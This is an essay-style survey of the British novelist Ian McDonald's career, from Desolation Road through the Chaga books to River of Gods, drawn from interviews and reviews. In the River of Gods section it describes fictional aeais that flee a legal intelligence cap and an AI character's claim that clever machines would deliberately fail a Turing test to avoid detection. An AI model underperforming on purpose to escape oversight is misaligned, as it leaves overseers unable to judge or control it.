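# Ian McDonald, science-fiction novelist: the career from Desolation Road to River of Gods and after

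## Who is Ian McDonald, and how did the career begin?

Ian McDonald (born 1960) is a British science-fiction novelist who lives near Belfast and has published since 1982. He is best known for long, crowded novels set in countries that English-language science-fiction writers used to overlook, above all *River of Gods* (2004), which takes place in India in 2047. He has won a Hugo Award, chosen each year by members of the World Science Fiction Convention, and several BSFA Awards, chosen by members of the British Science Fiction Association and the British Eastercon convention.

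McDonald's father was Scottish and his mother Irish. He spent his first five years in Manchester and has lived in Northern Ireland ever since, including through the whole of the Troubles, the political and sectarian violence that lasted from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. When interviewers ask where his books come from, he usually starts with his life there.

### Northern Ireland as a post-colonial society

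McDonald gave the fullest version of that answer to Nick Gevers (2001) in *Future Remix*, an e-mail interview for the British magazine Interzone. He told Gevers he would say "Third World" only in a sense that included Northern Ireland. His reasons were that two large social groups had been historically engineered into opposition, and that the economy depended on the public sector, with the police as a kind of samurai elite. The population was highly political and able to arm itself if ignored. The place was remote and its infrastructure poor. A newly monied class was rising fast without full participation in either Irish or British society, and both communities felt culturally inferior and kept re-engineering their traditions. He saw a colonial withdrawal "that failed half-way through" behind all this.

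In *Ian McDonald* (2006), an interview with the American science-fiction trade magazine Locus, McDonald called Northern Ireland "England's last colony". He said it had the usual post-colonial mix of nationalists, unionists and terrorists, so writing about empire from the colony's side came naturally to him.

People have questioned this comparison, as McDonald acknowledged in Lightspeed's *Ian McDonald*, an interview from around 2011, where he said that he stood by it. It is a stretch economically, since Northern Ireland is rich beside Kenya or India, but it holds up better on politics and standing, which most of the items on his list concern. He later put it more neatly in *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com*, where he told Cory de la Guardia that he had insisted on "developing world" when writing those books, and that the term is fractal: every nation has developing and under-developed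 nations inside it. On that version, the same pattern appears at different scales, so Belfast need not be as poor as Nairobi to fit it.

McDonald told Gevers that poorer societies offer more material for fiction because they are changing more than the West, and change brings conflict, which brings story. In Fantasy Hotlist's *new ian mcdonald interview* (2010), he added that thirty years of violence at home predisposes a person to look for similar situations elsewhere. He also said there that he wanted to know how a society's divisions become "the hidden narrative of a nation", which a visitor has to be subtle to pick up. The same outlook put him off science fiction about hidden princes and ruling dynasties, because he thought dynastic rule was an irresponsible way to govern billions of people. He preferred stories about ordinary people whom events catapult into something extraordinary.

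He also has a plainer reason. He told Lightspeed that Northern Ireland is one of the least science-fictional places in the world to grow up in, so he had to set his stories elsewhere. The United States was as foreign to him as India or Turkey, so he might as well choose somewhere interesting.

Most of these explanations date from 2001 or later, when he had already written the African books and was working on the Indian one, so he may have simplified his motives in hindsight. But the first novel supports his account, since its Mars owes a good deal to a stay in Africa in 1984.

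### Extro, Asimov's and Bantam

McDonald began to write because he had no job. He was just out of university, where he had studied psychology, and Britain under Margaret Thatcher had three million unemployed. He told de la Guardia that there was no work at all in Northern Ireland. One day he bought a science-fiction magazine called Extro at Belfast Central Station, read it through and decided he could write stories like that. He sent one in. The editor, Paul Campbell, accepted it and paid him in cash in a Belfast bar, and McDonald spent the money on a guitar.

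He misremembers the details slightly. He told Locus that the episode happened in 1983, and he calls the story "The Island of the Dead". Locus's science fiction index lists it as "The Islands of the Dead", in Extro for April/May 1982. The singular title first appeared with the 1988 reprint.

Extro published only three glossy issues, all in 1982, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Extro* lists Brian Aldiss and Christopher Priest among its contributors, along with Bob Shaw and James White, the two established names in Northern Irish science fiction. McDonald's story was in the second issue, so the copy at the station was presumably the first. Campbell had announced plans for a fourth and fifth issue when the bank manager went back on an overdraft arrangement. The magazine closed £7,000 in debt, according to a newsletter of the time cited in Fancyclopedia 3's *Extro*.

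As McDonald remembers it, that left no other market for fiction in Britain or Ireland. In fact, Interzone had also started in 1982, but it did not publish a story of his until 1989. He tried America instead. Shawna McCarthy, then the editor of Asimov's, a leading American science-fiction magazine, bought "The Catharine Wheel", a story set on Mars, and ran it in January 1984. The magazine printed three more of his stories by the end of 1985.

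McCarthy then moved to Bantam Books in New York and wrote to tell him. She said she had always liked his stories and asked whether he had thought about writing a novel, and he began to consider it. McDonald also had a commercial reason, telling Pete Crowther (1991) in *Desolation Road*, an interview for the magazine Fear, that "people starve to death writing short stories". The first version of the novel was half as long again as the published one and quite different, and he had to rewrite all of it. Bantam issued *Desolation Road* as a paperback in February 1988, the same month as *Empire Dreams*, a collection of ten stories, five of them new. He had published about five magazine stories by then.

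### *Desolation Road*

The novel is set on a terraformed Mars, altered so that people can live there unprotected. Dr Alimantando, a scientist crossing the desert, meets a green figure who claims to have travelled through time. He then finds a dying, seven-hundred-year-old machine that helped remake the planet for an agency called ROTECH, and it bequeaths itself to him. He uses its parts to build an oasis beside a railway line and, after too much wine, names the place Desolation Road instead of Destination Road, as he had intended.

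Other people turn up, mostly by accident. A train crew throws off Rajandra Das, a tramp with a gift for machinery. A pilot crash-lands and cannot repair her aircraft. A crime lord arrives, pursued by assassins, an industrial chemist and his mother get off at the wrong stop, and identical triplets fall in love with the pilot, who eventually marries all three. The story moves in episodes from household to household and widens into politics and war as the founders' children grow up. Fantasy Literature's *Desolation Road by Ian McDonald* calls it a generational epic, which is fair, although no single character gets as much attention as an epic hero would. McDonald told Crowther that he deliberately gave people only as much depth as the plot needed, because more would have made the book at least three times as long.

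The style of *Desolation Road* is usually called magic realism, fiction that tells marvellous events in the same plain way as ordinary ones. The best account of how it works on Mars is *Magical Realist Mars*, by the novelist Jo Walton (2009). She argues that everything in the book makes literal, technological sense, yet all of it feels like magic. McDonald gets this effect by making figures of speech literally true. When the text gives Rajandra Das "the power of charming machinery", it means that machines really do love him, not just that he is a good mechanic. Walton finds plenty of similes in the book but no metaphors, because whatever looks like a metaphor is a fact about that world.

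McDonald has said that *Desolation Road* drew first on Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles*. He found it under its British title, *The Silver Locusts*, when it was the only science fiction for sale on the Liverpool–Belfast boat. He read it during a long, boring night crossing and, he told Crowther, did not like it until he went back to it. He took from it a loose, episodic form, with a huge cast and room for ordinary people, that told the story of a place more than of a person. The image that stayed with him most was of Black Americans leaving the South for Mars as if for Zion. Years later he read a story in the magazine *Omni* about a richly terraformed Mars, where the craters of the largest volcano served as a church organ, and he then read everything he could find on the subject.

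The other influence was Gabriel García Márquez, the Colombian author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. McDonald thought science fiction had to aspire to realism or nobody would believe it, and he wanted to see how far he could play with that in a magic realist novel. He expected critics to call such a book a contradiction in terms because science fiction isn't realistic to begin with.

The third influence was Africa, where McDonald was in 1984, at the start of the great drought. He told Gevers that the feel of his Mars came together only then, in a story called "Cirrus Minor" that is now lost. He already had the setting, since "The Catharine Wheel" was in print that January. In Africa he found a way to make it different from Bradbury's Mars, which he described as small-town America in the sky. He came to see his own version as a mixture of India and Australia. Walton sees the result in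 the book's treatment of the frontier. Science fiction since Bradbury had used Mars to replay the settling of the American West, and McDonald combines that history with others from elsewhere on Earth.

He also enjoyed breaking rules. "Desolation Road in many ways is a series of science fiction clichés", he told Crowther, adding that he had done perverse things with each of them. Travellers in time-travel stories, for instance, are traditionally forbidden to change history. In the novel, ROTECH has aimed an ice comet at the desert to add water to the air, not knowing that anybody lives there, and cannot call it off. Dr Alimantando goes back in time and registers the town, so the danger never arises and the residents only dream of the other outcome. Everyone then wants the time machine, because a device that can rewrite the past is the ultimate weapon. The novel also brings in, on the other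 side, the invaders' fighting machines from H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

*Desolation Road* won the Locus Award for best first novel, which readers of Locus magazine vote on, and was shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a juried prize for the best science-fiction novel published in Britain. It has remained especially popular with other writers. Cory Doctorow wrote at Boing Boing in 2001 that it was one of the books that had influenced him most, and Walton had a passage from it read at her wedding.

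### Borrowing and remix

Reviewers immediately noticed the novel's obvious debt to Bradbury and García Márquez. Locus called it a cross between the two, and McDonald was delighted ("Spot on!"), saying this was the effect he had wanted. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *McDonald, Ian* treats the comparison as a joke that is inaccurate only because it omits a third model, the American writer Cordwainer Smith. The entry describes McDonald as taking short cuts through other writers, rather than writing pastiche, to reach the exact gesture he needs for a point about, for example, the human meaning of terraforming. It adds that such intense sampling is more common in the visual arts, where people more easily see it as a conversation. It also identifies the technique in *Hearts, Hands and Voices* (1992), where the model is the British writer Geoff Ryman.

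McDonald set out a theory to match his practice in a guest-of-honour speech at a Swedish convention, printed as *Speech by Ian McDonald* (McDonald, 1992). He announced that cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction about computer networks, corporations and street life, was dead, and that people were asking what came next. He argued that cyberpunk had succeeded because it fitted its decade exactly, showing small people in a world of huge companies who used technology in ways its makers never planned. Whatever followed should fit the 1990s just as closely, he said, and the form of the 1990s was the remix. He read out a speech from his novel *King of Morning, Queen of Day* (1991), in which a bicycle courier argues that technology has made the remix possible and that it is now everywhere, in music, film plots and imitation-Victorian furnishings. McDonald added the example of the mountain bike, which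 its inventors had put together from parts of other bicycles. He said a new science fiction should remix its own past and draw on the rest of the world too.

When Gevers later raised the subject, McDonald replied more bluntly, "So? Doesn't everyone?" He said that Baroque and Classical composers had happily reworked one another's themes, and that the idea of the artist who creates out of nothing was left over from Victorian romanticism.

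The two defences don't fit together very well, because if eighteenth-century composers were already remixing, the remix is hardly a product of the sampler. The older argument seems better for a novelist, who needs only books to borrow from. Neither defence shows that a particular borrowing is any good. The Encyclopedia's test is more useful for that, since it asks whether the borrowed gesture serves a purpose. In *Desolation Road* it generally does. McDonald gives Bradbury's episodic Mars different settlers and a different history, and he uses the rule about time travel to save the town.

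The complaint McDonald heard most often from readers was that *Chaga* (1995), in which alien vegetation spreads across East Africa, repeated J. G. Ballard's *The Crystal World*. He told Gevers that he had never read Ballard, rather than defending the book as a remix. In the 2006 Locus interview, he said that he hadn't read much Ballard.

### *Ares Express*

McDonald kept going back to his Mars. The Locus index lists four more short stories set there between 1992 and 1997, and a second novel, *Ares Express*, followed in 2001. Bantam had dropped him by then. Earthlight published the novel in London and reprinted *Desolation Road* to go with it. McDonald insisted that it was a companion to the first book, "not a sequel, prequel, any kind of quel". The two share the landscape, the steam trains and a couple of characters. The heroine of *Ares Express*, Sweetness, comes from the people who live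 aboard a great train, the *Catherine of Tharsis*, and the plot is partly about how stories work.

*Ares Express* is inconsistent with *Desolation Road*. It has an enormous roof over a valley that nobody in the earlier book mentions. McDonald first replied that he had never said the roof wasn't there. His better explanation was that the computers that terraformed the planet had produced a range of possible Marses, and *Ares Express* might take place on a different one, perhaps the best.

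He had once imagined a book of about a thousand pages covering the twelve centuries between "The Catharine Wheel" and the opening of *Desolation Road*. That book has never appeared, and neither has the farewell novella he promised an editor some years before he spoke to de la Guardia. He said he had the idea and the characters but could no longer find the voice, because *Desolation Road* was "a young man's book" and he was someone else now.

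## What did McDonald write in the 1990s?

Between 1989 and 2000 McDonald published seven novels, two novellas as separate books, a second story collection (*Speaking in Tongues*, 1992) and a graphic novel. He did not return to Mars in any of the novels. He told Crowther that he did not want to fall into "the trap of sequelitis" and liked everything to be different. The books differ a good deal, but he kept coming back to Ireland and to what happens to people without power when a very powerful technology arrives.

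The first of them, *Out on Blue Six* (1989), is the one he would rather forget. It takes place in the Compassionate Society, one enormous city whose rulers have made pain and unhappiness illegal. A cartoonist called Courtney Hall makes one rebellious statement and must flee the Ministry of Love, which polices "pain crimes". In a second strand, an amnesiac called Kilimanjaro West joins a troupe of unlicensed artists and slowly finds out what he is. The novelist Paul McAuley (1991), in *Out On Blue Six reviewed by Paul J. McAuley*, called the setting a "disneyland dystopia". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups the book with other British novels about failed utopias from the Thatcher years, and credits McDonald with trying to rescue socialist ideals while admitting fair criticisms of them.

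McDonald told Gevers that he couldn't look at the novel. He said that everyone has a bad book in them and that he hoped he had got his out early. The only thing he still liked was the heroine's name, which he took from a Scout hall in Belfast. The novel still has a small following, and Cory Doctorow wrote a foreword for the 2014 reprint.

### The Irish books

McDonald considers three of the novels an "Irish Trilogy", although they share no characters and belong to three different kinds of fiction.

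He wrote the first, *King of Morning, Queen of Day* (1991), out of irritation. He had read *The Book of Kells*, a fantasy by the American writer R. A. MacAvoy, and found it fun but full of what he called "American Oirishness". Such fantasies left out modern Ireland. He complained to Crowther that Dublin had the worst heroin problem in Europe and that nobody would learn that from MacAvoy. He decided he could do better, wrote a short story for *Empire Dreams*, and expanded it into a novel that he delivered eighteen months late.

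The novel follows women of one family in Sligo just before the First World War and in Dublin in the 1930s and 1989, according to From the Heart of Europe's *August Books 17) King of Morning, Queen of Day*. In each period, creatures from an Otherworld break into ordinary life. McDonald told Crowther that the fairies of the first part were, in a way, psychological manifestations. Each generation reworks the mythology of the one before, so the creatures change along with Ireland, and by the last section the book reads rather like cyberpunk. This reflects McDonald's view that people had heavily engineered the Celtic legends for political ends during the century, and that Irishness, like any other culture, had to keep changing or die. The novel won the 1992 Philip K. Dick Award, a juried prize for science fiction first published in the United States in paperback. The Science Fiction Awards Database's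 *Philip K Dick Award 1992* lists Elizabeth Hand and Richard Paul Russo among the judges.

*Hearts, Hands and Voices* (1992), which Bantam published as *The Broken Land*, moves the Irish conflict to an invented land in the far future. The Proclaimers rule an empire with ordinary machinery. Their subjects, the Confessors, can alter DNA directly through the human nervous system, so they grow their houses and vehicles. They also graft the heads of their dead onto trees, where they keep a kind of vegetable consciousness. Imperial troops destroy the village of a girl named Mathembe for sheltering rebels. She becomes a refugee, loses her family in a burning city, lives on a giant riverboat and searches the camps after a peace agreement has divided the land. EBSCO's *The Broken Land* finds traces of Southeast Asia, Eastern Europe and South Africa in the setting as well as Ireland. McDonald told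 Gevers that the book was more or less a reworking of the Irish War of Independence.

Mathembe refuses to speak, and she knows that nobody would listen if she did. McDonald meant her silence as a symbol for the young in Northern Ireland, who are offered "off-the-peg attitudes, identities and solutions" by older people with a vested interest. The novel ends with a new kind of genetic engineering that makes telepathic communion possible. McDonald called this slightly over-convenient, and his first ending was much darker. In *Hearts, Hands and Voices reviewed by John Clute*, the critic John Clute (1992) complained of McDonald's novels in general that "we have been there before". The complaint is fair for this one, given how much McDonald took from Geoff Ryman, but its grown technology was useful practice for the Chaga, which McDonald later said he had been feeling his way towards.

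In *Sacrifice of Fools* (1996), McDonald finally wrote about Belfast directly. Eight million aliens, the Shian, arrive on Earth in 2001 and trade their technology for the right to settle. The authorities bring eighty thousand of them to Ireland as an experiment, hoping that a third community will break down the division between the existing two. Jo Walton, writing for Reactor, says that the first question anyone asks is whether the aliens are Catholic or Protestant. Then somebody murders a Shian family. A Catholic policewoman, a Shian lawyer and Andy Gillespie, a Protestant ex-convict who learned the alien language in prison, look for the killer, sometimes together and sometimes at cross purposes. Walton particularly admires that all three have to arrange childcare before they can investigate.

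McDonald modelled the Shian on cats. They hunt, the sexes look much alike, and they feel sexual desire only in two short seasons a year. Beside them, as he intended, the Troubles look like a contest between human males. He told Gevers that he had wanted a tool for examining the conflict and was not recommending the experiment, because trinities tend to be unstable. The novel was shortlisted for the Tiptree Award, which honours science fiction that explores gender. Its police force is called the Northern Ireland Police Service, nearly the name the real force took in 2001. McDonald calls this his only accurate prediction.

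### *Necroville* and the price of resurrection

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In fiction it usually means tiny machines that can take apart and rebuild matter, including human bodies. McDonald explained its attraction in his 1992 speech in Sweden, when writers still preferred black holes as a subject. He guessed that at most sixty people would travel to a black hole before the year 30,000, whereas nanotechnology would change every part of every life on Earth.

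McDonald originally wanted to make *Necroville* (1994), published in America as *Terminal Café*, as a graphic novel with the artist Bill Sienkiewicz. Sienkiewicz could not be found, so McDonald made a different graphic novel, *Kling Klang Klatch* (1992), with David Lyttleton and kept the *Necroville* idea for prose. Its premise is Tesler's Corollary, which Fantasy Literature quotes: "The first thing we get with nanotechnology is the resurrection of the dead."

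The Tesler-Thanos Corporation resurrects the dead in synthetic bodies, and can do it again whenever necessary. The new bodies never fall ill or grow old, and can take any appearance. But the resurrected remain legally dead, with no standing as human beings, and must pay the corporation for their revival through years of contract labour. After nightfall they must keep to their own districts, the necrovilles. According to Fantastic Fiction, they already make up almost a third of the world's population and are the backbone of its workforce.

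When Gevers asked whether this was a comment on industrial relations, McDonald said he hadn't thought of it, though there might be something in it. He had started from envy. The dead would be better-looking and healthier than the living and would last for ever, so the living would use their existing power to hold them back. The living would also have a financial reason, because "Dead investments could totally devastate the economic system."

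He did not spell out how, but the arithmetic is simple. Money invested at 3 per cent a year grows about nineteenfold in a century and about 370-fold in two. Heirs, taxes and bad luck normally break up a fortune long before then, but an owner who never dies can keep it. If the dead could hold property on equal terms, they would in time own most of it. Debt alone would not prevent that, since a worker with unlimited years can pay off any fixed sum. The living therefore also need the legal rule, which is what makes the underclass permanent. McDonald connected all this with an old literary convention. Because people can't have immortality, they tell stories in which its drawbacks make it not worth having. Dracula is one example, and in *Necroville* the price is "fiscal and contractual".

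The action takes place over one night, the Day of the Dead, in and around the Saint John necroville in Los Angeles. Santiago Columbar, a drug designer who has tried everything else, intends to die and come back, and he invites four old friends to meet him there. Meanwhile, the Freedead are approaching Earth in ships. They are resurrected workers who woke to corporate servitude in deep space, rebelled, and now control everything beyond Earth orbit. One of the friends, a lawyer called YoYo, investigates the theft of a dead woman's memories and discovers that the case is part of the Freedead's campaign for legal recognition. Another is the estranged son of Adam Tesler, who runs the corporation. The Freedead kidnap him, and he eventually has to take over his father's business to guarantee the rights of the dead. A third has caught a virus from his dead lover, and it is turning his flesh into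 plastic.

Joe Sanders's *Necroville by Ian McDonald* (2019) outlines a novel in which the Freedead win and the dead gain the right to deal openly with the living and to go into space.

In *Necroville reviewed by Lawrence Person*, Lawrence Person (1996) spent half his reading time thinking the book might be the most brilliant science-fiction novel ever written and the other half wondering why it was so dull. He thought twelve pages about the societies of the Freedead held more original ideas than many popular writers manage in a career. But he found the characters hard to remember, and several minor ones deliver long speeches about what everything means. He pointed out that only two of the five stories contribute to the main plot. Sanders's outline supports this, since Santiago's night could be removed without changing how the revolt ends. Publishers Weekly, however, promised in *Terminal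 Cafe* that the book would pull readers in immediately and hold them to the last page. The novel reached the BSFA shortlist for 1994.

"The Days of Solomon Gursky", a novella that Asimov's published in 1998, takes this premise much further. McDonald reasoned that in a society like this one the dead would eventually become the norm. The restrictions would then fall on the living, and "meat life" would be as confined as life in the womb. Later still, people give up ordinary life altogether and become colonies of tiny, half-biological machines that can die and reassemble any number of times. This makes interstellar travel practical without exceeding the speed of light, and it allows the same minds to survive into the extremely distant future.

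McDonald published a smaller book, *Scissors Cut Paper Wrap Stone*, in the same year (1994). He got the idea from reading the designer Neville Brody on authoritarian typefaces. He imagined a typeface so authoritarian that people would obey whatever it spelled out, and then other images that cause terror, wipe the memory or kill. In the book, the man responsible for these images goes on a Buddhist pilgrimage around the Japanese island of Shikoku, trying to come to terms with what he has made.

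### The Chaga

The Chaga books were McDonald's first long work set in the developing world. They began with a story, "Toward Kilimanjaro" (1990), and continued in two novels, *Chaga* (1995) and *Kirinya* (1998), and the novella *Tendeléo's Story* (2000). One of Saturn's moons vanishes, objects from space strike the tropics, and an alien growth, the Chaga, starts to spread from Kilimanjaro. It resembles both a rainforest and a coral reef, and absorbs whatever organic matter it meets. McDonald took the idea from the Genesis device in the *Star Trek* film *The Wrath of Khan*, which transforms a world in one burst, and slowed it down. The Chaga advances only ten metres a day, so people have time to flee it, study it, or decide to move in.

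He also wanted the aliens to come to the White Mountain instead of the White House, where they arrive in the standard story. His main character, Gaby McAslan, is an ambitious Irish television journalist who goes to Nairobi to cover the growth. By the time of *Kirinya* she lives inside it, while her former lover Shepard, a scientist, is aboard a huge alien craft between the Earth and the Moon, according to Risingshadow's *Kirinya*.

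The Chaga turns out to work like nanotechnology that people can learn to control. Inside it, goods cost almost nothing to make, so skills matter more than possessions. McDonald's example was a copy of a Lexus that trades for a haircut, because really good haircuts are scarcer. Such a society needs nothing from Western companies and could put them out of business. Rich countries resist, with little hope of success.

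McDonald told Gevers that if the Chaga is colonialism, it is "a unique kind", because the people of the poor South can transform it to meet their own needs. He called it a symbiosis. He had introduced the idea in the Swedish speech, where he illustrated William Gibson's line that "the street finds its own uses for things" with the Walkman and the training shoe. He then said that Africans were moving from an iron-age to an information-age society in fifty years, and that almost all of them could fix a car. These are sweeping claims about a continent, but they explain the books' optimism.

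The symbiosis is harder on some people than McDonald's summary suggests. The Chaga still takes land without the consent of the people who live there. The Chaga is also a gift from space, so readers can learn more from the novels about what Africans might do with a new technology than about how a real country could escape dependence on richer ones.

*Tendeléo's Story* at least addresses the first problem. Its heroine is a fourteen-year-old Kenyan, a clergyman's daughter, who loses her village to the Chaga and ends up among the refugees and street gangs of Nairobi. McDonald had wanted to write about her for some time but was wary. He had made Gaby an outsider because he was one himself, but Tendeléo was an insider, and he was "not black", "not female" and "not Kenyan", he told Gevers. He relied on his time in East Africa and the experiences of a Zairean refugee he knew, and he worried about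 it throughout.

He eventually thought that it had worked. PS Publishing printed only 800 copies, according to the McDonald site of Lysator, a Swedish computer club, but larger publishers soon reprinted the novella in anthologies. Locus Online's *Poul Anderson, Ian McDonald win Campbell, Sturgeon Awards* (2001) reports that in July 2001 the novella beat stories by Stephen Baxter and Lucius Shepard to the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, a prize for the year's best science-fiction story shorter than a novel. The prize is good evidence that the story succeeds as science fiction, but not of what Kenyan readers thought of it. McDonald planned a last novel, *Ananda*, to bring Gaby back to Africa from exile, but he had put it aside by 2001, and it has never appeared.

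### The break with Bantam

Bantam had published at least eight of McDonald's books by the end of 1995. It paid a large advance for *Chaga*, which it renamed *Evolution's Shore*. The book got good reviews but did not sell especially well. A large advance makes moderate sales look worse because the publisher pays it against future royalties. Bantam then turned down *Sacrifice of Fools* and *Kirinya*. McDonald mockingly paraphrased its reasons, saying it wouldn't know anything about "that Irish stuff" or "that African stuff".

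McDonald told Gevers, "Why does a publisher dump anyone? You don't sell enough books". Years earlier, at a Swedish convention panel (Lysator has the transcript), he had heard the editor John-Henri Holmberg explain that publishers generally give a writer about three novels to become profitable. McDonald called this frightening, though Bantam had been patient with him by that standard.

He also said that people saw *Kirinya* as anti-American. "Balls", he replied. He admitted to being against American corporatism, but said this no more made him anti-American than laughing at the boy band Westlife made him anti-Irish. Readers had some grounds for the charge, given what the Chaga does to Western capitalism. But it doesn't explain the break with Bantam very well, because Bantam had already published *Chaga*, which has the same premise, and also refused a murder story set in Belfast. Poor sales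 account for both refusals. Only McDonald's side is on record, but a writer would normally rather lose a publisher over politics than over sales, which makes his answer easier to believe.

By 2001 McDonald was well known in Britain but had no American publisher. He hoped to find one with *Ares Express* and a very long novel he was already calling "that Indian stuff".

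## How did McDonald come to write near-future India?

McDonald's fiction about near-future India goes back to a lunch in 1999 with his agent, John Parker, and his editor at the time, John Jarrold. After a good deal of wine, they got on to Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* (1901), in which an Irish soldier's orphan grows up on the streets of Lahore and becomes a spy for the British. McDonald asked why nobody had written a science-fiction equivalent on the same broad scale. As he told *Locus* in 2006, Jarrold answered, "Well, I think it's your job to do it then!"

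McDonald knew that Kipling was an awkward model, because many readers think of him as a writer who celebrated empire. He argued that "the past is another planet" and that Kipling had honestly tried to understand the India he met. When McDonald told the story to Lightspeed about five years later, he left out Kipling. In that version they drank champagne and discussed Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, Vikram Seth's *A Suitable Boy* and Arundhati Roy's *The God of Small Things*. They could have discussed all four novels, but he also named *Kim* in SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, soon after the Locus interview, so the earlier version seems more reliable. The later list is a better guide to the kind of book he wrote, because *Kim* stays mostly with one boy, whereas McDonald wanted a fat social novel that could follow a change through every level of a society.

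India was in the news while he thought about it, as Western companies were moving software and telephone work there. He saved web pages about the odder results. His favourite was about call centres, which gave their staff British names and showed them old episodes of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with waiting customers. He told SFFWorld that the idea was to outsource cyberpunk along with everything else. He also noticed that British Asian music and style had become fashionable in Britain, as Irishness had been a little earlier.

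When Gevers interviewed him in 2001, the novel was called *Cyberabad*, and McDonald's private subtitle was "A Khyberpunk novel". He had eleven main characters, a setting in 2049 and a delivery date of June 2002. His stories usually start as pictures in his head. For this one, he had pictured a garland of orange flowers floating on a river, a dog beaten to death for defending a guava tree, and Mr Nandha, an "AI assassin", crossing the northern plain by high-speed train.

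June 2002 passed, and McDonald did not begin writing until 2003, after a research trip to India. He saw the usual tourist places, then sailed down the Ganges for three days, camping on sandbars, to reach Varanasi, the holy city where most of the novel takes place. He was in the country for the cricket World Cup final, which India lost to Australia. He also visited Nepal and came home with the idea for a separate story. He reckons that a writer never uses 90 per cent of the research but has to do it all, because nobody can tell beforehand which tenth will convince the reader. Simon & Schuster published the book in London in 2004 as *River of Gods*. By then he had moved the story to 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence.

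### The blind men and the elephant

The India of *River of Gods* has broken up into about a dozen states. Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi, has had three years of drought. Its neighbour Awadh, which includes Delhi, is building a dam upstream. Bengal is towing ice from the Antarctic. Bharat's prime minister, Sajida Rana, drifts into a war over water, partly because she wants to save her government from a Hindu fundamentalist party.

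Her chief adviser, Shaheen Badoor Khan, is the only Muslim in that government. He becomes involved with Tal, a "nute", one of a new third sex that people enter through surgery. Tal designs sets for *Town and Country*, a soap opera performed entirely by artificial intelligences, or aeais. The aeais also play the actors who supposedly play the parts, because the public follows the stars' private lives as closely as the plot. A stand-up comedian inherits a power company that aims to draw energy from other universes. An American scientist comes to India to find a colleague in hiding who may be able to explain an object, far older than the Earth, inside an asteroid.

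American laws called the Hamilton Acts restrict how intelligent an aeai may be. Vector (2006), the British Science Fiction Association's critical journal, gives the limit as level 2.8, at which people cannot tell an aeai from a human being 95 per cent of the time. Generation Three aeais, which exceed that limit and are vastly more capable than people, take refuge in Bharat, where the rules are looser. Even Bharat, though, employs "Krishna Cops" to hunt unlicensed aeais and "excommunicate", or destroy, them. One of these policemen, Mr Nandha, hunts with his own aeais, named after Hindu gods.

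The law has a loophole that the Indian critic Gautham Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, identifies as important to the plot. A Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, but an aeai soap star tells a journalist that any aeai clever enough to pass would be "smart enough to know to fail it". The test therefore catches only machines that don't understand its purpose or don't try to avoid detection.

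McDonald tells all this through a large group of characters, mostly strangers to one another. Publishers Weekly counts nine protagonists and Vector ten. He had in mind the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part and decides that an elephant is like a tree trunk or a snake. He told SFFWorld that a single narrator would have had to explain the whole country in lectures. The plot also depends on a huge conspiracy, which works only if it is very hard for anybody to see all of it. Several characters reach the end of the book without finding out what has happened, though their own stories are complete.

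The other model was John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which McDonald had read as a teenager and remembered as one of the first science-fiction futures that felt lived in. Brunner built an overcrowded world from ordinary scenes and scraps of news, advertising and conversation. McDonald wanted the same breadth but got it from his characters' viewpoints instead of a collage.

The method makes the opening hard to follow. Shenoy found that the book became easier after about a hundred pages, and the novelist Christopher Priest, reviewing it for the Guardian, called it "a turn-page-back book". Mark Teppo, in the online magazine Strange Horizons, was happier with the switching between characters. He regretted leaving each one at the end of a chapter, but only until he turned the page and met another he had missed. The separate plots finally come together in a section of about 150 pages called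 "Ensemble".

*River of Gods* won the BSFA Award for best novel and was shortlisted for the Hugo and Arthur C. Clarke awards. In Britain it came out as a mainstream title, and shops stacked it at the front. Pyr, a new science-fiction publisher, released the American edition in 2006, after McDonald had, by his own account, been out of print in the United States for ten years.

### A mind that can copy itself

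McDonald gave Lightspeed the fullest account of the thinking behind the aeais. He said he wasn't convinced by the way people tend to imagine an artificial intelligence, as a miniature human in a box that thinks the way they do and about the same things. He argued that human intelligence evolved in response to particular physical and social surroundings, none of which a program has had, so one that thought like a person would merely be imitating human intelligence, with none of its own.

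He then asked what constraints a program would have. A human mind stays in one place, and what it knows decays with time. A program can travel only if somebody carries the computer or if it copies itself to another one, but it can then keep copying itself indefinitely. Much of human thought, including the fear of death and ideas about marriage and criminal law, rests on the assumption that there is only one of each person. A mind with a thousand copies would have little reason to share that assumption.

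That is a good reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't show what the difference would be. McDonald turned to Hinduism for an idea of what it might be. As he described it, small gods build up into bigger ones, and those into bigger ones still, up to the trinity of Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva. A huge artificial intelligence might likewise consist of thousands of smaller ones, none of them fully aware of belonging to anything larger. In the same way, the whole of the novel's show *Town and Country*, cast included, turns out to be part of one superintelligent aeai, which uses it to study how human beings make stories out of their lives.

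McDonald was pleased "aesthetically" to have found a non-Western model, but it was less foreign to Western thinking than he made it sound. Marvin Minsky, one of the American founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that minds are built from many small agents, none of them intelligent alone. McDonald's small aeais are more intelligent than Minsky's agents, but the architecture is much the same.

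McDonald would not have enjoyed the comparison with Minsky, whom he called "dead wrong" and "deeply dull" when he spoke to Gevers in 2001. He was objecting to a different idea of Minsky's, that people would one day give up their bodies for better ones of metal and silicon. To McDonald this was the old religious contempt for the flesh, which he said the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich had practised in her cell centuries earlier. He thought machines would have to become more like living things instead, because evolution works in any environment.

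McDonald's attack on Minsky and his account of the aeais share the premise that minds take their form from their surroundings. But the greatest aeais in *River of Gods* have no bodies and far outstrip human beings, which makes them look rather like the disembodied superintelligence he had laughed at. The book avoids plain inconsistency because the aeais find this a limitation: they want to understand human life and can't do it from inside a network. One of them goes through a journalist's suppressed childhood memories because, as Teppo reads the scene, it wants a drama it hasn't invented. The aeais also have Aj, a young woman who can see into strangers' lives and stop an army of robots by raising her hand. She is looking for her parents, and it turns out the aeais are using her to learn what being human is like.

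### *Cyberabad Days*

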